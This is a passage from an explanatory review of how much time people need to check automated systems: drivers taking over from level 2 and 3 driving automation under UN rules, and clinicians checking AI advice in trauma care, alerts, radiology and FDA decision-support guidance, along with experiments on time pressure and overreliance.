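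Drivers do not always take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget. In one of the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, average takeover times were almost identical with budgets of 4 and 7 seconds (1.75 and 1.79 seconds). In another experiment, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15. Once drivers have enough time for the preparations they consider necessary, they may have no reason to wait longer.

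### Acting before understanding the scene

Volunteers in the BMW simulator who had 7 seconds instead of 5 used the extra time partly to decide and partly to carry out the manoeuvre. They braked about a second later and steered about 1.4 seconds later, but still had more time left before reaching the wreck. More of them steered around it instead of braking. Three of the drivers with 5 seconds stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free.

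Even drivers given 7 seconds did not change lanes carefully. Most drivers who moved into the middle lane used the side mirror, but in both groups only a minority looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a crash in either group.

A comparison group drove the same route manually and met the same wreck. With 7 seconds, drivers taking over from the automation reached average peak accelerations of 5.67 m/s², about three times the manual drivers' 1.78 m/s². Manual drivers with only 5 seconds averaged 2.89 m/s², so two extra seconds did not make up for having lost track of the road. The groups were small, with 28 usable takeovers and 13 manual drives, but the differences from manual driving were large and statistically significant. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second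 and 7-second takeovers was not statistically significant.

Lu, Coster and de Winter tested how well people understood traffic after watching it for between 1 and 20 seconds. They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes from the viewpoint of a driver in the middle of three lanes, with four or six other cars around. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast.

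Participants needed longer to judge some features of the traffic than others. They knew which lanes the cars were in after about 3 seconds, and watching longer did not improve this significantly. The number of cars they placed became more accurate up to about 7 seconds, and the positions up to about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. One explanation is that people can judge a car's speed only by watching it move, and they first have to find it. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, because participants divided their attention roughly equally between the mirrors and the road ahead in the first few seconds and later looked mostly ahead.

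An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds seems very short compared with these results. A driver who acts that quickly spends part of the time looking up from another task, and so sees the road for less time than a participant who watched a 3-second scene. The driver may know which lanes are occupied but have only a rough idea of how many cars there are and how far away they are.

The scenes were harder than real traffic in some ways. Every car's speed was within 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) of the viewer's, and a driver would notice a car approaching at 15 m/s much sooner. A real driver can also concentrate on the one car that matters. The test was easier in other ways, because participants were watching from the start, knew that questions would follow and did not have to drive. The 20 seconds is therefore not a minimum for a safe takeover.

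In one simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers needed a time budget of at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were driving themselves. Other simulator research suggests that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds after taking over to regain fully stable control of the car.

Participants in the motorway study could not tell how well they were doing. Those who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not place the cars noticeably worse than the others. Manufacturers therefore cannot safely set a time budget by asking drivers whether they felt ready.

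### How long the budget should be

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but recommendations in the studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers in these studies took over in 2.65 seconds on average, leaving an average buffer of 6 seconds within the recommended time. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

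Designers should not treat that ratio as a rule. In eight of the 11 studies the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Two of those eight tested only one budget. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 10 would be better still. So the 6-second buffer partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. One experiment tested buffers directly and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a preset rate.

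The right budget also depends on speed. Researchers in one study considered 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In 7 seconds, a car covers about 156 metres at 80 km/h and about 253 metres at 130 km/h. Longer budgets therefore need sensors with a longer range, unless the car has advance information about the problem, as it does for an upcoming motorway exit. At 130 km/h, a car with a reliable sensor range of 300 metres can give its driver at most 8.3 seconds before it reaches an obstacle that only its sensors can detect.

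Liang and colleagues argue that a time budget can also be too long. In their account, results improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, then peak and slowly decline. They argue that extra time beyond the peak adds little safety and makes takeovers inefficient and less comfortable. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

The evidence for the declining side of the curve is much weaker. The curve is a proposal for others to test, and its vertical axis combines safety with comfort and efficiency. The researchers who warned about false alarms compared only 4 and 7 seconds in their experiment, so they had not measured the effect of very long budgets. In a different study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. A budget that is too short can lead to a collision, while one that is too long mostly causes annoyance. Evidence that drivers start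 to ignore early requests would change this balance, but until someone finds it, a designer who is unsure should choose the longer budget.

### Errors that come without a request

At level 2 the driver may get no signal to take over. If the car follows an old lane marking towards a barrier, the software may not detect the error, and the driver has to notice it by comparing the car's path with the road. This checking is unusually demanding because the driver has to do it continuously and almost always finds that the car is right.

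Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side. It starts to drift sideways at 0.4 metres per second and reaches the line after 2 seconds. For the first half-second, the drift looks like the small corrections the car makes constantly. That leaves the driver about 1.5 seconds to recognise the error and start steering.

Drivers took over faster at level 2 than at level 3 in the data that Zhang and colleagues collected, with averages of 2.14 and 2.80 seconds. In their model, the gap is about half a second when other conditions are equal. The shorter times do not make level 2 supervision reliable, because drivers in those experiments were told to watch the road and most of the events were probably easier to see than a slow drift. Even an average of 2.14 seconds would be too slow in the drift example.

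The averages also leave out the greatest danger, that the driver does not notice the error at all. For level 2, the share of errors that drivers miss is therefore more informative than how fast drivers respond to the others. These misses are omission errors, like those the students in the simulated cockpit made when their conventional monitoring aid gave no alert. A driver on a long motorway journey has to stay attentive for much longer than the students did.

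Drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one, again counting only those who responded. The larger benefit is probably that the request alerts drivers who would otherwise have noticed nothing. A level 2 car cannot alert them when its software doesn't detect its own mistake, but it can monitor whether the driver is watching the road. UN rules treat level 2 systems separately from level 3, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) gives the approval rules for "driver control assistance systems", in force since September 2024.

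### What UN rules require if the driver does not respond

Level 3 cars need a fallback because some drivers will not respond in time or at all. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane for long periods. It applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, according to UN treaty records, and at first limited speed to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

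The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time it lasts the "transition phase". If the driver does not resume control during that phase, the car must carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure for reducing the danger to its occupants and other road users. The car also does this after a severe failure. The manoeuvre can include stopping on the hard shoulder, beside the road or in the car's own lane. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, though normally not in the first 3 seconds.

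These rules change what happens when a driver misses the deadline. In the BMW simulator, a driver who did nothing would have hit the wreck. A car approved under Regulation 157 must stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system may operate, and must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. If everything works as required, the car stops instead of crashing. A stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous, but much less so than one that hits an obstacle at 120 km/h.

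The simulator results remain relevant because the driver can override the system at any time. The fallback protects against drivers who respond too late. But a startled driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds, before understanding the scene, may interrupt a controlled stop and swerve into an occupied lane.

Some requirements help drivers regain that understanding. The car must control the wipers, demisting and lights as needed so that the driver can see out. Built-in displays must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the transition demand begins. A phone or tablet in the driver's hands may keep playing, although handheld devices slowed drivers more than any other distraction in the experiments.

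In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Officials revised its fallback requirements before the vote. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the many existing regulations that the forum might also amend at that session.

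The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29-199-07* (2026). For a car that still depends on its driver, such monitoring could record the drivers whom experiments leave out of the average, including those who never respond.

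## How long clinicians have to check AI advice, and what they do with it

Clinicians often have longer to respond than a driver approaching an obstacle, but few researchers have measured how much of that time they spend checking AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Among the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes, 39 used accuracy as their main measure and only nine used time or efficiency. Timing the whole task also doesn't show how long the clinician spent checking the AI's answer.

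### Twelve trauma cases of about two minutes each

In the trauma experiment that supplied the timing for the transfusion example, Mastrianni and colleagues recorded both when clinicians answered and whether they were right. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and nurse practitioners from six US health systems took part online. The team excluded one person's answers because of technical problems with the videos, leaving 34 participants.

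Each participant worked through 12 cases drawn from the records of injured children. A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, which took between 73 and 108 seconds. Participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the voice stopped. For each child, they had to decide whether to give blood and whether a neurosurgical procedure was necessary. Together, the participants faced 816 decisions.

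The researchers chose hard cases, in which a statistical model put the child near the middle of the risk range for one of the two treatments. For transfusions, two physicians determined the correct answer by reading the records independently. For neurosurgery, the researchers treated what the hospital had done as the correct answer, which assumes the hospital was right.

Participants saw three cases without AI support and three with a display that summarised the findings as the voice reported them. In the other six, the display also gave a recommendation on each treatment when the voice stopped. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. No real AI produced the display, because the researchers wanted to control the errors.

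| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary with recommendation, against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means correct decisions were more likely. Only the first comparison was statistically significant, so the experiment didn't establish that adding a recommendation to the summary helps (last row of the table). Clinicians were right about 55% of the time without AI. With the summary and recommendation, they were right 64% of the time when they decided before the voice stopped and 68% when they decided afterwards.

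AI support had no detectable effect on how long the clinicians took to decide. They ran out of time in only 8 of the 816 decisions, which would score 99% on a time-reliability curve, but more than a third of their decisions were wrong. The low number of timeouts therefore doesn't show that 30 seconds was enough.

The deadline was also not what stopped most participants from checking. About half of the first answers came after the ambulance report and vital signs but before any examination findings. Participants later changed only 11% of their first answers.

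### What happened when the advice was wrong

Participants never saw about a third of the recommendations (134 of 408) because they had answered and moved on before the advice appeared.

Correct recommendations appeared in time for 203 decisions. Participants had already chosen the wrong answer in 66 of these, and switched to the right one in only 15. They anchored on their first answers and so lost most of the benefit of good advice.

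Wrong recommendations appeared in time for 71 decisions, and the final answer agreed with the wrong advice in 34 of them. That overreliance rate of 48% is misleading because in 26 of the 34, the participant had chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. Among the 31 decisions where the participant had already answered correctly, the advice changed only two. In another 12, the participant first answered after seeing the wrong advice, and half of those answers were right. The numbers are small, but they show why experimenters need to record what people think before the advice arrives, so that they can distinguish people who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it.

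Changed answers seem to explain only part of the overall benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation prompted people to reconsider, and one emergency physician told them that disagreement "forces me to stop and think". But participants moved from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in only 16 of 408 decisions, or about four percentage points, while the gain over no AI was at least eight points.

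Part of the difference seems to have arisen before any recommendation appeared. Among answers settled while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone, though the displays were identical until then. Some of this gap comes from how answers were counted, since an early mistake that someone later corrected counts as a late answer. Sixteen corrections are too few to explain the whole gap, so chance probably contributed.

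Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One surgical resident thought they might be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. Most participants regarded the summary as fairly objective and did not worry about it, but a summary that leaves out a finding can mislead as badly as a bad recommendation.

The experiment has clear limits. The participants worked at a computer, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask, and all came from hospitals that provide the highest level of trauma care. The simulated system was wrong a quarter of the time, which may be more or less often than a real product would be. The experiment also tested only one deadline, so the results cannot show the effect of a longer or shorter one.

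### Minutes to check the medical literature

Participants in the trauma experiment could check a recommendation only against facts they had just heard. Checking the medical rule behind a recommendation means consulting research, which takes minutes.

Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, measured how much such a search helps. Participants used a conventional search engine to check their own answers rather than AI advice. The 109 participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and eight nurses. They first answered 16 clinical questions from memory, taking 34 seconds on average. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy (the answer is yes).

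They then answered the same questions again using a search engine of 733,138 medical articles, with 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search per question. The clock stopped while the system retrieved documents. In *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019) explain that they based these limits on an earlier experiment, in which clinicians averaged 6.1 minutes per question (standard deviation 3.1 minutes).

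| How participants rated their search time | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Less than enough | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Just enough | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| More than enough | 36.1% | 64.7% |

People who felt rushed benefited much less from searching and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than people who felt they had plenty of time. A hurried check can therefore be worse than no check.

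The table sorts answers by how rushed participants felt, not by the limit the researchers set. A difficult question could make participants both feel rushed and answer wrongly, so the figures don't show how much an extra three minutes would improve accuracy. Even participants who felt they had more than enough time were wrong on about a third of the questions.

Few clinicians have that much time during a consultation. According to van der Vegt and colleagues, the average primary care consultation lasts less than five minutes in 18 countries with about half of the world's population. A three-minute search would take more than half of such a consultation. Their protocol cites a study at a Dutch hospital where clinicians spent an average of under five minutes on each question, and chose a ready-made clinical summary over a search of the research literature 78% of the time. A language model can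 now summarise the same research in seconds, but the clinician then has to check that summary as well as the original AI advice.

### Seven seconds for an alert

Clinicians often receive advice from software as a pop-up in the patient's electronic record. Most measured times come from fixed-rule alerts rather than AI, but the clinician faces a similar choice between accepting the advice, rejecting it and looking into it.

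Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, studied an alert in clinics around Detroit. It appeared when a doctor ordered something other than the recommended antibiotics for a bacterial sinus infection, or ordered more than five days of treatment. The alert showed the recommendation in one sentence and offered a pre-filled prescription. Doctors took a median of 7 seconds to respond, and half of the responses took between 4 and 15 seconds. The share of patients who received the recommended treatment rose from 7% in the months before the alert to 30% in the same months a year later.

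In seven seconds, a doctor can read a sentence and accept a prescription, but can hardly check whether the recommendation suits the patient unless they already know. Boettcher and colleagues point out that most people diagnosed with acute sinusitis don't need an antibiotic, and the alert did not cover whether to prescribe one. A doctor could therefore accept correct advice about which drug to give and still prescribe one the patient doesn't need.

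Other timings are similar. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians took a median of 7 seconds (range 2 to 68) to review alerts about drugs that may work poorly or cause harm because of a patient's genes, though there were only 26 alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under 5 seconds each.

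By comparison, the medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues needed minutes per scenario and spent about a quarter of that time in the drug reference, which nobody could open and read in 5 seconds. But a quick click doesn't prove that the clinician never checked, because the check may come later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, and the reasons they selected most often were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. When they accepted the alert's preselected order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so the click on the alert was often not their final decision.

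Doctors who override an alert may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, and reports that override rates can exceed 90%. An expert who recognises a false alarm at a glance and a tired colleague who dismisses every alert leave the same log entry. A hospital could tell them apart by comparing how each responds to alerts that later prove right and to those that prove wrong.

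### Reading scans with AI

AI can make radiologists faster or slower. It roughly halved reading time in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* and in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which covers CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. It saved less time on liver scans in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* and on mammograms in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, both radiologists took longer with AI.

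| Scan | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound (median) | 6.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Liver CT, reporting every lesion (median) | 38 s | 30 s |
| Liver CT, reporting only suspicious lesions (median) | 18 s | 17 s |
| Mammogram, consultants (mean) | 81.0 s | 70.2 s |
| Brain aneurysm scan, senior radiologist (median) | 89 s | 103 s |
| Brain aneurysm scan, junior radiologist (median) | 107 s | 122 s |
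| CT for lung clots (mean) | 5.26 min | 2.61 min |

Radiologists may read faster with AI because it saves them some searching, as its makers intend, or because they stop looking for anything it missed. In the mammogram results, radiologists saved 18.0 seconds on scans without cancer and 11.1 seconds on scans with it, which is at least consistent with sensible use. One breast ultrasound reader's median time fell from 9 seconds to 3, which is less reassuring. Accuracy across all the ultrasound readers did not change significantly, but that average may not show how they did when the AI was wrong.

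Eye tracking gives a better idea of what radiologists do with the time. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and once without. The researchers placed boxes on 80% of the X-rays that showed a nodule or mass and, wrongly, on 20% of the healthy ones.

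When a box marked a real abnormality, radiologists looked at that spot 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without boxes. They then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray as a whole and looked at more of the lungs, which looks like checking. However, all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may be because the task was unfamiliar.

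The three readers behind this average also differed widely. One radiologist took a median of 5.2 seconds with boxes on these X-rays, while the other two took 13.2 and 14.6 seconds. The fastest reader's verdict matched the boxes on 95% of all the X-rays. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, this reader was right twice, compared with seven times without boxes. The slower readers were each right on at least 10 of these 12 with the false box shown. On another 12 X-rays, where the AI had missed the only abnormality, the fastest reader was right eight times without boxes and twice with the AI's output. The fastest reader was the most accurate of the three when the boxes were right and the least accurate when they were wrong, though three people are too few to establish a rule.

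A larger experiment found the same weakness with wrong advice, though Sánchez gives no reading times for it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Sánchez cautions that these figures don't transfer directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

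*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which people's only task was to proofread 200 radiology reports for planted errors, such as left and right swapped. The fastest human reader needed 25.1 seconds per report, and senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors. The readers checked only the text, and comparing an AI-drafted report with the scan itself would take longer. Even so, 25.1 seconds is longer than many of the reading times in the table.

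### Why urgent advice stays regulated in the United States

US law regulates medical software partly according to whether clinicians can check it. Under a 2016 act, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria: (1) it does not analyse medical images or continuous signals, (2) it works from ordinary medical information, (3) it offers recommendations without replacing the professional's judgement, and (4) the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. AI that reads scans fails criterion 1 however much time the radiologist has to check its output.

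In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with minor corrections on 29 January, it explains how it interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't legally binding. FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis. Such software therefore remains a medical device. FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

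| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the long-term risk of heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

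The two heart products could use the same blood pressure, smoking history and blood test. A doctor using the long-term prediction has time to read the supporting studies, repeat the blood pressure measurement and discuss the result at the next appointment. A patient who may have a heart attack tonight needs a decision before the doctor can do any of that. Similarly, someone with years of back pain can wait while a doctor considers referring them to a surgeon, but someone with a fresh spinal injury may need immediate treatment.

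The products on the left do not meet all four criteria because they give a single answer, and FDA reads criterion 3 as requiring options. However, the agency has decided not to enforce the rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing criterion 3, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. FDA now considers time pressure under criterion 4 instead. Covington points out that the overall approach hasn't changed and that software for urgent decisions is still regulated. The move does make the reasoning clearer, because criterion 4 depends on whether the clinician can check the advice within the time budget.

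FDA has still not defined "time-critical", as Covington notes, and its examples leave many cases unclear. The agency counts as time-critical software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, although the admission might be days away. At a public meeting in March 2026, an FDA official said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails criterion 4, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

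A developer could settle many borderline cases by timing clinicians, including slow ones, as they review the basis for a recommendation, and comparing the result with the time before harm occurs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for much the same comparison when a plant relies on manual actions. FDA says in the guidance that some developers may need to test usability, but at the March meeting the official had no specific tests to recommend. A developer with a borderline product therefore can't know in advance what evidence would be enough.

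FDA's premise that automation bias increases in urgent situations also needs more support than the single 2004 conference paper its guidance cites.

### What review before sale can replace

When clinicians have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, regulators can do part of that work in advance. Software classed as a device may still go unreviewed, since some types of device are exempt from review before sale. A review can cover most of what FDA means by the "basis": how the developer built the software, which patients the data came from, and how well the software performed in clinical studies. Specialists will judge these better than a physician with 30 seconds, because they have weeks to do it.

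Physicians seem content with that division of labour. Before their experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what a display should show about AI advice on transfusions. Fifteen wanted to see the patient information the model had used, but only three wanted to know how it was developed, and only three wanted to know how well it performed.

Review before sale can't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong. If a review finds that transfusion software is right 95% of the time, and a hospital uses it for 200 patients, about 10 will get wrong advice. One might have a mistyped blood pressure, and another might take a drug that keeps the pulse slow despite heavy bleeding. Only someone with access to the patient can discover such problems in time. The physician in the transfusion example did that kind of check in 14 seconds, without knowing anything about how the software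 worked. Urgent software can fail criterion 4 and still give its users time for a check like hers, as long as the display shows them which facts to look at.

Reviewers also can't work out from the software's accuracy how clinicians will respond to its mistakes. One of Matsumoto's radiologists accepted the false box on eight of the 12 healthy X-rays, while the other two accepted it on only one each. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on clinicians to catch errors, someone has to test that assumption with typical users, wrong advice and a realistic deadline. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds also seemed reasonable, but it did not hold in practice.

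## What shorter deadlines do to checking

People who check AI advice need their own judgement to compare it with, and time pressure can impair that judgement before they see any advice. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology at the University of Messina in Italy, and eight language models, on 60 multiple-choice clinical questions, 20 of which had a time limit. The trainees got 73.2% of the untimed questions right but only 49.6% of the timed ones. The models' score fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

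These figures probably overstate the effect of hurry, because the timed questions were different from the untimed ones and seem to have been harder. A time limit doesn't rush a language model through a multiple-choice question, so the models' lower score on the timed questions probably reflects difficulty or chance. Martinelli and colleagues corrected for difficulty by multiplying the trainees' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' two scores, and got 56.5%. This assumes the timed questions were harder for trainees to the same degree as for models, which is doubtful. If the correction is roughly right, hurry lowered the trainees' score by about 17 percentage points.

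The trainees all came from one school, and they answered the questions alone, without any AI advice to check. The models are also old. The team tested five in May 2024 and the other three (OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that November. Current models would probably score higher, which would widen the gap between the AI and a hurried doctor who is supposed to catch its errors.

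Time pressure also increases some kinds of mistake more than others. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants looked for target items in bags, sometimes with an automated aid. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. It fell by 9.4 percentage points when a bag contained a target and by 4.0 points when it didn't, so most of the drop came from missed items. A radiologist looking for a tumour that the AI has overlooked is doing a similar search, so time pressure may make an AI's omissions especially hard to catch.

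### Prescribing for aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how people make decisions when they are hurried and have AI advice. Lay volunteers played doctors and chose one medicine for each sick alien, using its list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The screen showed all the information they needed, so anyone who took enough time could find the best answer without medical knowledge.

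One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The rules also allowed vitamins, but tranquillisers were the better choice because they addressed four of the five symptoms and vitamins addressed only three. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

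The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. It gave a short reason each time, such as the alien's low blood pressure. The inferior recommendations were the hardest to catch. If the AI had suggested vitamins for this alien, a participant who checked only vitamins would have found that the rules allowed them. The participant would have had to check the other medicines to discover that tranquillisers were better.

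One group saw the advice before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. A third group got a random mix of puzzles in these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group never got advice. In the timed conditions, one clock counted down the whole session and another counted down 60 seconds for each alien. At zero, the second clock turned red and counted into negative numbers, but participants could keep working.

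In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them:

| Format | Score without / with clocks | Seconds per alien | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixture | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

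The three AI formats did not differ significantly in score, speed or overreliance without the clocks. With them, showing the advice first was the fastest format and had the most overreliance.

This problem was not visible in the scores, which were similar across the AI formats. An inferior medicine still earned half marks, and people who rejected bad advice did not always find the best answer themselves. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored about 70%, only four points less than the hurried participants who saw advice first. Hurried participants without advice scored 51%. The advice therefore prevented most of the drop in scores caused by hurrying, but people who saw it first caught fewer of its mistakes.

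### Habits that outlast the clock

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the clocks alternately on and off. Swaroop and colleagues expected that turning the clocks on would increase overreliance on advice shown first. Overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants seem to have kept their hurried habits once the clocks were gone. Those who started without clocks took their time in the first shift, then had a timed one. In their next untimed shift, they worked much as they had under pressure.

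Practice could explain some of this, since people get faster at puzzles, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. In the second experiment, people who saw advice first and never saw a clock averaged 76 seconds per alien over 20 minutes. In the first, people with the same kind of advice averaged 48 seconds in their untimed shifts, although their sessions also lasted 20 minutes in total. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experiments recruited different people and the first had breaks between shifts.

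If the same thing happens at work, hospital staff who are given more time after a busy spell may not return to careful checking straight away. The untimed shifts were only five minutes each, so the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts.

### Who overrelies

Swaroop and colleagues also ranked participants by how often they accepted wrong or inferior advice, and called the upper half "overreliers". In both experiments, overreliers in the first half of a session tended to remain so in the second half. In the second experiment, overreliers also worked faster.

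The tendency to overrely was fairly stable within a session, but the results don't show that there are two distinct types of people, because the researchers chose to divide the ranking in the middle. There was one exception to this stability. In the first experiment, people's overreliance during a timed first shift predicted their overreliance later, but overreliance during an untimed first shift did not. The untimed group had only 41 people, but the result suggests that a manufacturer can't identify the users most prone to overreliance by testing them without a time limit.

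Questionnaire scores for neuroticism, enjoyment of hard thinking and self-rated performance under pressure were also at best weakly related to overreliance, and none of the relationships was statistically significant. To find out who overrelies, an organisation would have to observe how people respond to advice that later proves wrong.

The best order for showing advice may also differ between people. Under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of the group that got a mixture of formats, about 45 people, so the result should be tested in another experiment before anyone builds a product that sorts users this way.

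### Staying near the first answer

More time can help people reject wrong AI advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 lay volunteers to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. With so few participants, the size of the gain is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

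Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion the longer they had to consider it, which at first seems to be the opposite result. Their participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and gave an initial answer before seeing the suggestion.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that anchoring explains both results. Moving away from a first answer takes effort, and people tend to stop as soon as they reach something plausible. Time pressure therefore kept the volunteers predicting students' results close to the AI's answer, which they had seen first, and kept the participants in the other experiment close to the answers they had already given. Most of the trauma clinicians described earlier similarly kept their first answers when correct advice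 contradicted them.

Rastogi and colleagues describe these biases with a formula for someone choosing between two answers, A and B:

odds of A over B = (evidence)^α × (AI advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each term in brackets is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours A over B. A person who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1. A person gives too much weight to the AI's advice if β is larger than 1, and to what they already believed if γ is larger than 1.

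Suppose a student's record favours failing by 3 to 1, and an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass. The advice favours passing by 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. With no prior belief, the correct odds of failing are 3 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.3 to 1, so the person should reject the advice. If β rises to 2, the person's estimate of those odds falls to 0.55 to 1, and they wrongly accept the advice. Any β above 1.3 has the same effect. For someone who has already answered, the first answer works like a prior belief, and hurry would raise γ instead. The formula describes the bias but doesn't give the size of a deadline's effect on either exponent.

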